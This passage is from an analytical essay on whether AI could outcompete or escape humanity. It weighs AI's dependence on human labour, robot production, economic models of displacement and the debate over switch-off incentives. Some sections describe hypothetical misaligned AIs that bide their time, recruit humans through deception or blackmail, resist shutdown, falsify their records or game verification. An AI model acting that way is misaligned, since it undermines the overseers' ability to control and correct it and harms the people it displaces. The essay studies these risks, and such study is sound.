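Critics also object to his use of history. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* argues that to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction, one should work out what the explosion would do, not extrapolate from past economic growth. This is a strong objection to the 2023 post, which relies heavily on ventures having always been small compared with the world economy. The 2014 argument is less vulnerable because it gives a reason for that pattern, namely that inventions spread and inventors need customers.

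### What keeps a data centre running for a year

An AI that somehow outgrew its rivals would still need a lot of physical work done. The table shows roughly what would go wrong if everyone who supplies or maintains one data centre stopped work on 1 January.

| What the data centre needs | When its loss would matter | Work that people do |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Within minutes or hours of a failure | Maintain pumps, fans and water supplies |
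| Electricity | Within days of a failure on the grid, once the backup generators ran out of fuel | Run and fuel power stations, repair lines, deliver diesel |
| Working servers | Over weeks and months | Replace cables, drives and power supplies |
| Spare parts | Over months | Make them and transport them |
| New chips | Over several years | Mine quartz, make silicon wafers, run and repair chip factories |

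The chips already in the building would probably last the year, but the grid probably wouldn't. Without electricity, the AI would stop even if every server still worked.

Robots have begun to do a little of this work. *Dans les coulisses de l'initiative de Meta*, a French report from September 2026, describes Meta's tests of robots from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB that replace network cables, restart servers and reinstall hardware in its data centres. These robots are slower than human technicians and work under supervision. Meta's inventory robots have trouble with cables and awkward angles, and their greyscale cameras can't pick out green indicator lights. But one worker worries that robots could take over up to 80% of the workload, according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026)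 reports that 72-ton machines from Built Robotics are helping to build solar power for Hyperion, Meta's largest data centre project.

Even if robots replaced every technician in a data centre, most of an AI's dependence on people would remain. *As If There Was Any Question About Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) treats Meta's robots as further evidence that data centres create few jobs. More people work in the power stations, mines, transport and factories that data centres rely on.

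Chip factories may be the hardest part to replace. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a machine from going wrong. The supply chain also crosses many borders. Forethought argues that no country could make advanced chips alone without a large short-term loss of productivity. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. An AI that seized one country would therefore still need chips or equipment from others.

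Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems running takes tens of millions of people. Nobody has done the detailed count she would like to see, but if her guess is even roughly right, an AI that killed everyone today would soon stop running. This is strong evidence against an AI killing everyone in the near term, but weaker evidence against one that takes control and keeps people working, or one that waits until it can do without them.

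### AI that people pay for

Hanson's secretive project has to fund itself while competing with the rest of the world. Real AI companies sell products to the rest of the world and raise money from it. They already want chips faster than factories can make them. Cotra says their orders are straining the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in a year or two, so she expects strong economic pressure to build more chip factories.

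The pressure would grow if AI could do any human job. Binder expects that investors would then pour capital into robots and automated factories, outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. An AI seeking more chips or robots wouldn't have to win them from human companies, because those companies would already be competing to build them.

The companies, not an AI, own the buildings and decide what runs in them, and they could stop building. But their investment undermines premise 3, that an AI must outcompete human economies to get resources on a large scale. People are supplying the resources because they expect AI to be useful, and a misaligned AI that seemed useful would benefit just as much as an aligned one. This leaves open whether ordinary buying and selling could then push people aside.

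### Many copies, perhaps with one set of goals

Hardware built to train an AI model can afterwards run many copies of it. Holden Karnofsky made an early estimate of how many in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that an AI able to do any remote job would arrive around 2036, and he took his cost estimates from an earlier report by Cotra. Training such an AI would take far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that the amount used in training could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people Google employed, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

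The hardware has since grown, and the predicted dates have moved closer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a very powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at those speeds would do as much work as 10 to 100 million people, although Amodei says in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the physical world might slow them down. The number of AIs could also grow quickly, because production of AI chips is doubling roughly every year. In an example from 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, a world that could run 270 million AIs one year could run about 540 million the next.

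A workforce that size matters for Hanson's argument because its members may not be independent. The interviewer Luisa Rodriguez quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, as telling her that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best models, "there's basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything. Such an economy might have thousands of nominally separate ventures, but a flaw in one model's goals could be present in every venture that used it.

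Copies of a model don't necessarily work together, though. Two rival companies could give copies opposite instructions, and each copy might follow its own. During an OpenAI evaluation, 1,200 agents tried to improve their shared internet infrastructure. This is some evidence that AIs can pool their efforts without being asked, but the agents were all working on tasks in the same evaluation.

In his post, Karnofsky assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and coordinate to do it, then asks whether they would succeed. On that assumption, he is probably right that spreading AI among many companies and governments wouldn't create a balance of power, since the AIs would all be on the same side. He also argues that a large population of AIs could find ways to protect itself from shutdown. But even hundreds of millions of copies couldn't replace a broken cable without robots or people to do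 it.

### How long AI will need people

Cotra calls AI systems "self-sufficient" if they, together with their factories, mines, power stations and robots, could keep increasing their numbers if every human died. She thinks such systems are more likely than not to exist within 10 years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that they never exist.

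Most of the disagreement is about the physical world. In years of reporting on robots, Lee has often seen them spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier he had visited Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour, and wrote that such robots seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, although they needed no obvious breakthrough. A robot able to replace people in general would be much harder to build, because it would need something close to a human hand and would have to run for years without constant repairs. Lee thinks getting from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, reliable robots would take another 10 to 20 years.

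Cotra thinks poor control holds robots back more than poor bodies do, and AI is improving their control quickly. She expects companies to train AI in the unwritten skills of chip workers because it would be profitable, and she expects future systems to learn unfamiliar jobs by reading and by trial and error. She also considers whether AIs could do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny self-copying machines based partly on biology. Nobody knows how to build these machines, so the possibility makes the answer less certain but offers little evidence that AI could do without the human economy.

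Robot production is growing from a very low base. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of them for research or marketing. Production was doubling every six months, but the paper warns against giving that rate much weight while the numbers are so small. The tightest bottleneck is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer made today went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 a year. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

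Their forecast supposes that robots become very useful and demand jumps at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. Wartime experience supports this. American fighter plane production was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War's demand shock and by 180% a year after it, but synthetic rubber production took four years to build up from almost nothing, even with huge government spending.

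If 30 million people keep AI going, as Cotra guesses, and each works 40 hours a week, they supply 1.2 billion hours a week. About seven million robots working nonstop could supply the same hours, and that many robots is roughly a year's output at the plausible 2030 rate. Real robots would break down and need charging, and the work is scattered around the world. Still, the comparison suggests that the number of robots may matter less than whether they can do the work, including repairing one another.

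### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast an economy could grow once machines could do all the physical work. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, such as the ore, electricity and machinery used to make aluminium, and the aluminium used to make aircraft. From the US government's 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. The doubling time is still well under two years after allowing for the time it takes to build things.

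The main reason is that people currently consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would also be pointless without workers to staff them. If factories could make their own workers, nearly everything they produced could go into expansion. A set of machines that can copy itself in a year would double every year if it made only more machines. If half the output went to people instead, the stock would grow by 50% a year and double in about 20 months, which matches Binder's figure for that case.

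His calculation assumes an AI that can do any human job at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to that. The calculation also describes an economy that is already automated. If growth started from today's factories, he expects total production would take several years to double and electricity generation would take about four. Assuming 2017 production methods probably makes the estimate too low, since those methods were designed around human workers.

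Some economic models imply much less growth. The podcast Justified Posteriors discussed one, co-written by Konrad Kording, that divides the economy into an intelligence sector and a physical sector. In this model, output levels off however much AI there is. Similarly, in a restaurant with one stove, a second chef may help, but a hundredth won't get any more meals cooked. Binder's model avoids this limit because AI can expand the physical sector, as if the chefs could build more stoves. Which model is closer to right depends on whether AI could actually do this, which is also at issue in the dispute between Cotra and Lee about robots.

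Lee expects machines to take over 95–99% of many jobs, with people doing the rest. This needn't prevent very fast growth. Binder points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. That economy would still stop if everyone stopped working. The economy could therefore start growing very fast many years before it could run without people.

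### A race between two growth rates

A simple calculation shows what rapid growth would mean for the claim that AI can't outcompete human economies. Let *s* be the share of world output that comes from an automated sector at the start, *g* its yearly growth rate and *h* the growth rate of everything else. The sector overtakes the rest after

*t* = ln((1 − *s*)/*s*) ÷ ln((1 + *g*)/(1 + *h*)) years

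Suppose the sector starts at 0.1% and the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year. If the sector doubles every year, *t* is 6.91 ÷ 0.664, or about 10 years. If it grows by 20% a year, which would still be extraordinary, *t* is about 45 years. The table shows how much *t* depends on the starting share.

| Starting share of output | Sector doubles every year | Sector grows 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
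| 0.01% | 14 years | 60 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 45 years |
| 1% | 7 years | 30 years |

Starting out 100 times larger only halves the time a sector needs, so being small at first is not much of an obstacle. The danger also would not be obvious from the sector's size. A sector that began at 0.1% of world output and doubled every year would still produce less than 3% after five years, but about 17% after eight.

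The result depends mostly on the gap between the two growth rates, and so on the assumption that the rest of the economy keeps growing at 3% a year. Hanson would reject that assumption because he argues that inventions spread, which would prevent anyone from keeping such a gap open for long. If the technology spread and the rest of the economy grew by 80% a year, a sector that doubled every year would need about 66 years to overtake it. If the rest also doubled every year, the sector would never catch up.

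The calculation also treats the automated sector as a single competitor. In practice it would consist of many companies that traded with the rest of the economy, and people would own them, at least at first. Overtaking the human economy would threaten people only if they lost control of those companies or of the AIs running them.

### Needing people without their consent

An AI would need to be self-sufficient to survive human extinction, but to take control it might need only enough people who would do as it told them. Lee thinks an AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces, who could carry out its instructions without much expertise. This might be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people, and he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

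Cotra worries most about how quickly that number might fall. Tens of millions of people would be hard to coerce, and many would notice what was happening. If AI needed only thousands or hundreds, prisoners or willing collaborators might be enough. She therefore wants researchers to track how many people AI depends on. Lee doubts that the number could fall to thousands while the work remains so widely scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, someone has to be in Chile to do it.

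Many of these people might not know who they were working for. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit allies through deception, blackmail or sincere promises of better treatment later. The allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names, so the operation would look like an ordinary business. An electrician paid to repair its power supply would not need to know that AIs were involved.

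Karnofsky also expects misaligned AIs to bide their time, mostly behaving well while people build more data centres and robots for them, just as would-be revolutionaries avoid attacking until they have a real chance of winning. Waiting lets an AI benefit from the investment and automation described above without competing for it.

But waiting is risky for the AI too, because its developers may retrain or replace it first. Waiting also gives people more chances to discover its goals, and any human ally could expose it. An AI that expects to be replaced within a year can't count on robots that may be ten or fifty years off, so it might act early and fail, or not act at all.

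People's control over electricity, chips and labour gives them power over an AI only if enough of them can act together to withhold these things. The tens of millions of workers AI depends on have never had to act as a group, and most have no way of knowing which data centre their work supports. A government could order a power company to cut off a particular data centre, but it would first need to know that something was wrong there.

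## Could market competition push people out without any AI breaking the rules?

Some economists worry that market competition could leave people with too little to live on, even if every AI obeyed the law. This could happen if the companies that run machines can always pay more for land and electricity than ordinary people can. The process would be slower than an AI recruiting unwitting electricians, and there would be no wrongdoing to give people a reason to stop it.

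### Two populations on the same land

Economists usually treat people as consumers and machines as things people own. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) drops this distinction. In its model, people and machines both supply labour and absorb the resources they need to last and multiply. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek explains in the Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, but he sees both as serving the same economic function. The model doesn't require the machines to be conscious or hostile.

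A simple version of the model has one resource that nobody can make more of, such as land. Output depends on the amount of land (*T*) and on the total work that people and machines do (*W*):

*Y* = √(*T* × *W*)

Korinek's own formula lets the landowners' share of output vary, and using a square root fixes it at half. A population grows if its members get more than they need and shrinks if they get less. His frontier is the set of combinations of human and machine populations that the land could support permanently with nothing wasted.

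Suppose there are 100 units of land, and each person or machine needs one unit of output a year. Without machines, the land supports 100 people, who produce 100 units. Half of this is wages and half is rent, and people need both to get by.

Adding a machine that does the work of one and a half people raises output by about 0.75 units, but the machine uses a whole unit, so the land can support fewer people than before. A machine that does the work of four people adds about two units and uses one, which leaves enough to feed another person. The threshold in this example is the work of two people. Machines that do less than that can only compete with people for resources, while more productive machines can benefit people if people get the surplus.

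Who gets the surplus depends on who owns the land. The table applies the formula to machines that each do the work of four people. In the cases where people own only part of the land, AI agents own the rest and spend the rent they collect on more machines.

| Who owns the land | People supported | Machines supported | Wage, as a share of what a person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines | 100 | 0 | 50% |
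| People | 133 | 67 | 25% |
| People own half | 93 | 218 | 16% |
| People own a quarter | 52 | 305 | 14% |
| AI agents | 0 | 400 | 13% |

Even when people own everything, the arrival of machines halves the wage. A machine that needs one unit a year does the work of four people, so no employer will pay a person more than a quarter of a unit. People still have work because of comparative advantage, but they live mainly on rent. As machines improve, the wage falls towards zero and ownership matters more.

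The economy in the bottom row works without human customers because machines produce goods for other machines. Korinek calls it a fallacy to argue that companies would never let consumers go broke, since nobody would be left to buy their products. In later slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), he writes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible".

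### How people could lose what they own

If machines keep getting more productive, Korinek concludes, both the value of human labour and the number of people will fall towards zero unless one of these conditions holds:

- People own everything, and AIs have no property rights of their own.
- AIs have no use for the scarce resources that go into the things people consume.
- Human labour remains essential for making something that AIs need.

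Data centres already use land and electricity, so the condition about scarce resources looks hard to meet. Richards and his co-authors rely on the condition about labour, which would fail if machines became self-sufficient. The remaining condition is ownership. Korinek's conclusion seems too strong, because people in the example who owned half the land would survive unless they sold or lost it.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, explain why people might sell their land to AIs. AIs could be more patient than people and could earn more from the same land, so they would outbid any human buyer. At first, AIs would mostly want things like silicon, which people have little direct use for, and their high productivity would make humanity as a whole richer. Later, as AIs multiplied, they would bid up the price of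 land and energy until many people couldn't afford them. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, if couples decided year after year that they couldn't afford the space and education they wanted for a child.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest forbidding people to sell their share of scarce resources to AIs, which would create what they call a human "reservation". Energy gets used up, so people would need permanent rights to a supply of it. Alternatively, governments could pay everyone an income that rose with the price of these resources. They could fund it by taxing land, which does unusually little harm because nobody can respond by producing less land. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that all of this assumes superintelligent AIs would not use their abilities to get rid of the property rights.

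### Machines that build machines

In Korinek's model, people are safe if they own everything. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a bleaker result in an economy where people do own everything. Consumers own all the companies and the entire fixed supply of electricity. Machines use electricity to produce consumer goods and new machines. The AI in each machine decides the split between the two, and it copies its own software onto every machine it builds.

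Each machine lasts for one round of production. An efficient machine builds exactly one replacement and turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. A self-promoting machine builds slightly more than one, perhaps because of a copying error in its software. Companies decide how much electricity each machine gets and can unplug it whenever they like. Ely and Szentes consider this a best case for people.

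Whether self-promoting machines spread depends on how much buyers know. If buyers can see exactly how each machine behaves, the market can set a separate price for each type. If self-promoting machines then sell for nothing, a company that owns one would lose money by giving it enough electricity to build more than one copy, so it would use less electricity and the type would never spread. But if buyers knew which machines were self-promoting and still paid the same for them, those machines would spread.

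If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine sells for the same price and gets the same electricity. If one machine in 1,000 builds an average of 1.02 copies of itself per round while the rest build one, and that advantage lasts, the formula for the automated sector's growth also applies here. The self-promoting machines then make up half the stock after ln(999) ÷ ln(1.02), or about 350 rounds.

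Consumers would barely notice this. If each machine produces three units of output, an ordinary one leaves two for consumers and a self-promoting one leaves 1.98. But another type that builds slightly more copies can then displace the self-promoting one. This continues until each machine needs its entire output to build its own replacement. At that point, no type can gain by diverting more output to copying, because none is left. This is the model's only stable equilibrium, and it leaves humans nothing to consume.

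Ely and Szentes prove which outcomes are stable, but not how quickly an economy would move from one to another. 350 rounds would take 1,750 years if each round lasts as long as an industrial robot, at five years, but only about 29 years if each lasts the month between versions of a piece of software.

### Why small deviations escape the market

Real buyers are somewhere between these extremes. They can't predict everything a machine will do, but they can measure its performance. Ely and Szentes find that such measurements aren't enough, however accurate they become.

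Suppose buyers measure how many copies a machine has made, with an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, and that large errors are rarer than small ones. Efficient machines then produce readings between 0.9 and 1.1. Buyers can tell a machine that makes 1.01 copies from an efficient one only when its reading is above 1.1, which takes an unusually large error. The table is based on the assumptions that the chance of an error falls steadily to zero as its size approaches 0.1, and that buyers scrap all the copies of any machine they detect this way.

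| Copies each machine builds | Chance that its reading gives it away | Average copies that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 0.1% | 1.004 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | Just under 1 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

The market stops machines that deviate a lot but not those that deviate only slightly. Halving the deviation halves the advantage in copying but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter, so a small enough deviation always leaves a net advantage. More accurate measurement would only make the successful deviations smaller and slower to spread. Machines that make 1.01 copies would need about 1,400 rounds to grow from one in 1,000 to half the stock.

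The general proof has the same form. If a machine builds *h* copies and the largest possible error is *a*, the average number that survive is at least

*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is less than *x*. At *h* = 1 this equals exactly 1. As *h* rises from there, the expression grows at a rate of 1 − *g*(*a*), where *g*(*a*) measures how common errors are right at the limit. Ely and Szentes assume that errors thin out smoothly, which makes *g*(*a*) zero, so a machine that builds slightly more than one copy always gains.

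The claim that any opacity at all leads to disaster depends on the assumption that errors are smooth, which is more realistic for most measurements. Suppose instead that errors were spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, with none outside that range. A machine making 1.01 copies would be detected 5% of the time, leaving an average of 0.96 surviving copies, so its type would die out.

### What would break the result

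*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes Ely and Szentes's result as a stark failure of the theorem that competitive markets are efficient. The failure occurs in a very particular market, and people could change several of that market's features.

The most important assumption in the model is that people can't alter a machine's software and each machine passes its own version on. In a real factory, the owner could install a checked copy of the original software on every new robot, so an error in one robot would never reach the next. A regulator could require owners to do this. The safeguard would help less where AI systems write the code or produce the training data for their successors, which Ely and Szentes give as a present-day example of AI reproducing itself.

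Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single noisy reading and don't record which machines descend from which. An excess of 1% is barely detectable in one machine, but after 100 rounds that machine's line of descendants would be 2.7 times as large as an ordinary one, which anyone tracking the whole line would see. Hadfield and Koh discuss registering AI agents, keeping records of their behaviour, and licensing them for work in areas such as finance and critical infrastructure. They also warn that agents might erase or falsify their records.

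Human ownership alone does not prevent this outcome, because the model already includes it. Consumers own the electricity, but each takes the market price as given, and no single owner could change the outcome by refusing to sell. Owners acting together could change it, as could a government that limited how much electricity went into building machines. The model has no government, and its consumers do not vote or protest as their consumption shrinks to nothing. The result is best understood as showing that prices alone cannot be relied on to protect human consumption.

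Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a similar leak that doesn't require machines to copy themselves. Companies use AI agents for more work than people can check, and some of that work passes every test without doing what anyone wanted. One of their examples is an AI tutor that keeps students happy by giving them the answers. They define the wasted activity as

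*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*

where *L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the share that people can verify, and *τ* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the agents follow human intentions. With 100 units of work, *s* at 60% and *τ* at 0.9, the waste is 4 units. If *s* falls to 20% and *τ* to 0.7, it is 24. This activity uses real electricity and equipment, so it competes with human consumption, yet it counts as output in official statistics. GDP could therefore boom while people became worse off. Catalini and colleagues want companies and governments to invest heavily in verification and to make companies liable for what their agents do.

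### Selection can also favour helpful AIs

In Ely and Szentes's model, machines that serve themselves win because helping people never gives a machine an advantage. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine a case where it does. They start from an idea that the novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863, long before Richards and his co-authors did. Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on them.

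AIs of the same lineage share model weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many of them at once. People do most of the repairs, and if they give priority to the AIs that have helped them, helpfulness works like insurance. Suppose a selfish lineage doubles in a normal year but shrinks by 90% in a year with a serious failure, while a helpful one grows by 60% in a normal year and shrinks by only 10% in a bad one. After four normal years and one bad one, the selfish lineage is 1.6 times its original size and the helpful one is 5.9 times.

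This mechanism is fragile. Lo and Zhao show that it fails if people can't tell helpful AIs from selfish ones well enough, or if AIs become too good at repairing themselves. Even without better self-repair, a growing AI population could leave each AI with too little human help to make a difference. Picking out the helpful AIs also takes effort but benefits everyone, so people have a reason to leave it to others. And selection may favour too little helpfulness to keep the human population from declining.

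But the model also gives some support to premise 1, that AIs need resources that depend on people. If AIs can't recover from failures without human help, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions they can't drive the number of people to zero. People would lose this protection if AIs no longer needed their help.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and his colleagues extended the worry from markets to governments and culture. They argue that institutions have served people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. If machines became better at nearly everything, people could lose this influence without any AI seeking power. People would earn and spend less, so companies would have less reason to make what people wanted. Governments would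 get their revenue from AI companies and have less reason to listen to voters. Losing influence over one institution could speed up the loss of influence over others, since a government that didn't depend on its citizens might not defend their property.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, compares this with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which it describes as states that earn most of their income from oil rents and so have little incentive to look after their people. The comparison is useful, but the paper goes too far in claiming that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich, and the Saudi government spends heavily on its citizens while giving them little political power. That suggests people could stay comfortable in an AI-run economy but lose their say in it. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found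 oil, and its people have kept both their comfort and their political power.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, is unconvinced by the economic part of the argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he accepts that people may stop earning wages, but he sees no reason why AIs would own anything. If they don't, all income goes to the human owners of capital, who can have AIs invest it for them. If AIs do earn wages, companies can keep making more AIs until those wages fall to the cost of running one, as happens to machines in Korinek's model when people own everything. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50%. Similarly, a reader commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that shareholders often have little idea what their companies are doing but still receive the profits.

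Davidson expects the world to stay in the row of the land example where people own everything. He may be right, but that row shows only the total for all people. Most people own little land or capital, and someone with none would have to live on a quarter of what they need. Davidson agrees that this points towards a great concentration of wealth and power. He guesses that everyone losing power to well-aligned AIs is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

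Losing the ability to earn a living also makes people more dependent on the state. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may have nothing to fall back on. Those who think humans could lose power gradually add that formal ownership can lose its meaning, as when the British government collects taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how it spends them. Critics answer that kings lost their power through civil war, revolution and at least two royal executions, which looks more like an AI takeover than a gradual loss of power.

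Voters could act before it came to that. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes AI-run companies called A-corps, argues that governments could tax these companies' assets and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, let an A-corp grow only as it proved trustworthy, or require developers to vary their training methods so that AIs didn't all end up with the same goals. These measures are sensible but depend on governments still answering to voters. *Position* therefore calls for taxes on AI before governments lose the incentive to pass them. An AI-run company that owns property would also move the economy away from the arrangement that is safest for people in Korinek's model.

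### Who is bidding for chips and electricity

In 2018, Korinek saw hints of competition between people and machines in the rising pay of programmers and the price of land in Silicon Valley. Darden School of Business reported that technology companies spent $20 billion building server farms that year. Fortune put Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion, though part of that is for things other than server farms.

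Demand from AI data centres can affect ordinary buyers through memory chips, which phones and laptops also need. If data centres order more memory than factories can make, its price rises, and phone makers have to charge more or sell fewer phones. People who buy the cheapest phones would be affected most, since they can least afford to pay more.

The law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates from both parties in the November 2026 American midterm elections campaigned on electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Their campaigns show that voters notice the competition for electricity, or think they do, but not how much of any bill is due to AI, since bills also reflect fuel prices and the cost of maintaining the grid.

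This bidding supports the mechanism in Korinek's model, in which whoever earns more from a scarce resource can price others out of it, but it doesn't support the catastrophe. People own and run all of the companies involved and receive the profits as shareholders, and no AI is buying memory for its own purposes. Being unable to afford a new phone is also far less serious than being unable to afford food. Companies can build more memory factories and power stations within a few years, whereas the danger in the model comes from resources that nobody can make more of.

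### What there would be to switch off

If market competition did lead to disaster, the shutdown half of the argument would be hard to apply. Premise 4 is that people would notice a dangerous AI, but here no single AI would be dangerous. Each would be doing a job somebody was paying for, and official statistics might show the economy booming. Unplugging one company's machines would achieve little, because another company could buy the electricity. In Ely and Szentes's model, companies can unplug any machine they like, and consumption still falls to zero.

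Switching off all the machines at once would work, but it would hurt the people who had come to depend on them. In the land example, an economy where people own everything supports 133 people with machines and only 100 without. A full shutdown would leave a quarter of them with nothing to live on, even if everybody else adjusted overnight. Once people's share of the land had fallen to half, the land would support only 93 of them, and they would gain by switching off the machines and taking back the rest. But by then AIs would own half the land and produce most of the output. People would have the least reason to use a kill switch early on, when they could most easily stop the process.

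The off switch could still help people enforce their legal ownership of AIs, perhaps without ever being used. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people might keep that ownership by threatening to turn off the computers the AIs run on, provided that the AIs weren't too far ahead of them. If the gap grew too wide, they write, people would be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

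Davidson thinks the slowness of the process is a reason for optimism, because people would see the problem developing, understand it better than anyone can today, and have powerful AIs to help them solve it. Lo and Zhao draw the opposite lesson and want effective ways of rewarding helpful AIs to be in place while people still have the power to shape them. Davidson's optimism is reasonable for people who still own capital or have a vote that counts. Those who lost both early would see the problem just as clearly but could do much less about it.

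## Would an AI have a reason to avoid being switched off?

Threatening to turn off an AI's computers works only if the AI would let people do it or couldn't stop them. Premise 5, that people could switch off a dangerous AI, depends on the same thing. Researchers have argued for years about whether a capable AI would try to stay on.

### Fetching the coffee

LeCun believes that machines have no drive to survive unless someone builds one in. Stuart Russell replies that an ordinary task is enough to give a machine a reason to stay on. A machine told to fetch coffee, he says, "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

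In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell describes a toy model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot has nothing like fear or ambition, but its best plan is to press the button, however small the chance that the person will switch it off. If that chance is 1%, pressing the button raises the probability of delivering the coffee from 99% to 100%.

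Tony Zador, who wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator* with LeCun, objected that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If pressing the button carried a 2% chance that somebody would destroy the robot, its chance of delivering the coffee would fall to 98%, and it would do better to leave the person alone. Russell answered, correctly, that this was a different model from his. He had shown that an ordinary task can give a robot a reason to avoid shutdown, but not that this reason would outweigh everything else. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could protect its off switch with a force field without hurting anyone. Russell replied that researchers are trying to prevent that too.

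LeCun gave five replies of his own:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay on.
- Designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's objective.
- They would also keep a way to add new safeguards later.
- Any machine, however intelligent, is vulnerable to physical attack.
- A second machine designed only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power.

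The reply about finished errands doesn't apply to jobs that never end, such as running a power grid. The last two replies are about who would win a fight, so they assume that the AI might resist. The remaining reply is about safeguards. LeCun compared an AI without them to a car without brakes, and pointed out that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximising clicks once the harm became clear. Russell thought this proved his point, since capable people had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions. Both seem right, but Facebook's software had no way to resist the correction.

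Bengio summarized the dispute as one over whether people could make an AI's goals match their own. He suspected that a 99.9% chance of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

### The Off-Switch Game

Russell had already helped develop a possible remedy, which is to make the AI unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) imagines an AI that cares only about what is good for a certain person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The AI is considering an action. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off. If the action is worth *U* to the person, the payoffs are as follows:

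| What the AI does | If the person would switch it off | If the person would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | *U* | *U* |
| Proposes the action and waits | 0 | *U* |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the AI estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting for a person to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average if the person always judges correctly, because they will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The AI therefore does best by waiting and leaving its off switch alone.

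Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) }

The first term is the expected benefit of the good actions the person would allow, and the second is the expected harm of the bad actions the person would stop. In the example, these are 6 and 8, so Δ is 6. The proof resembles a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

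Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*

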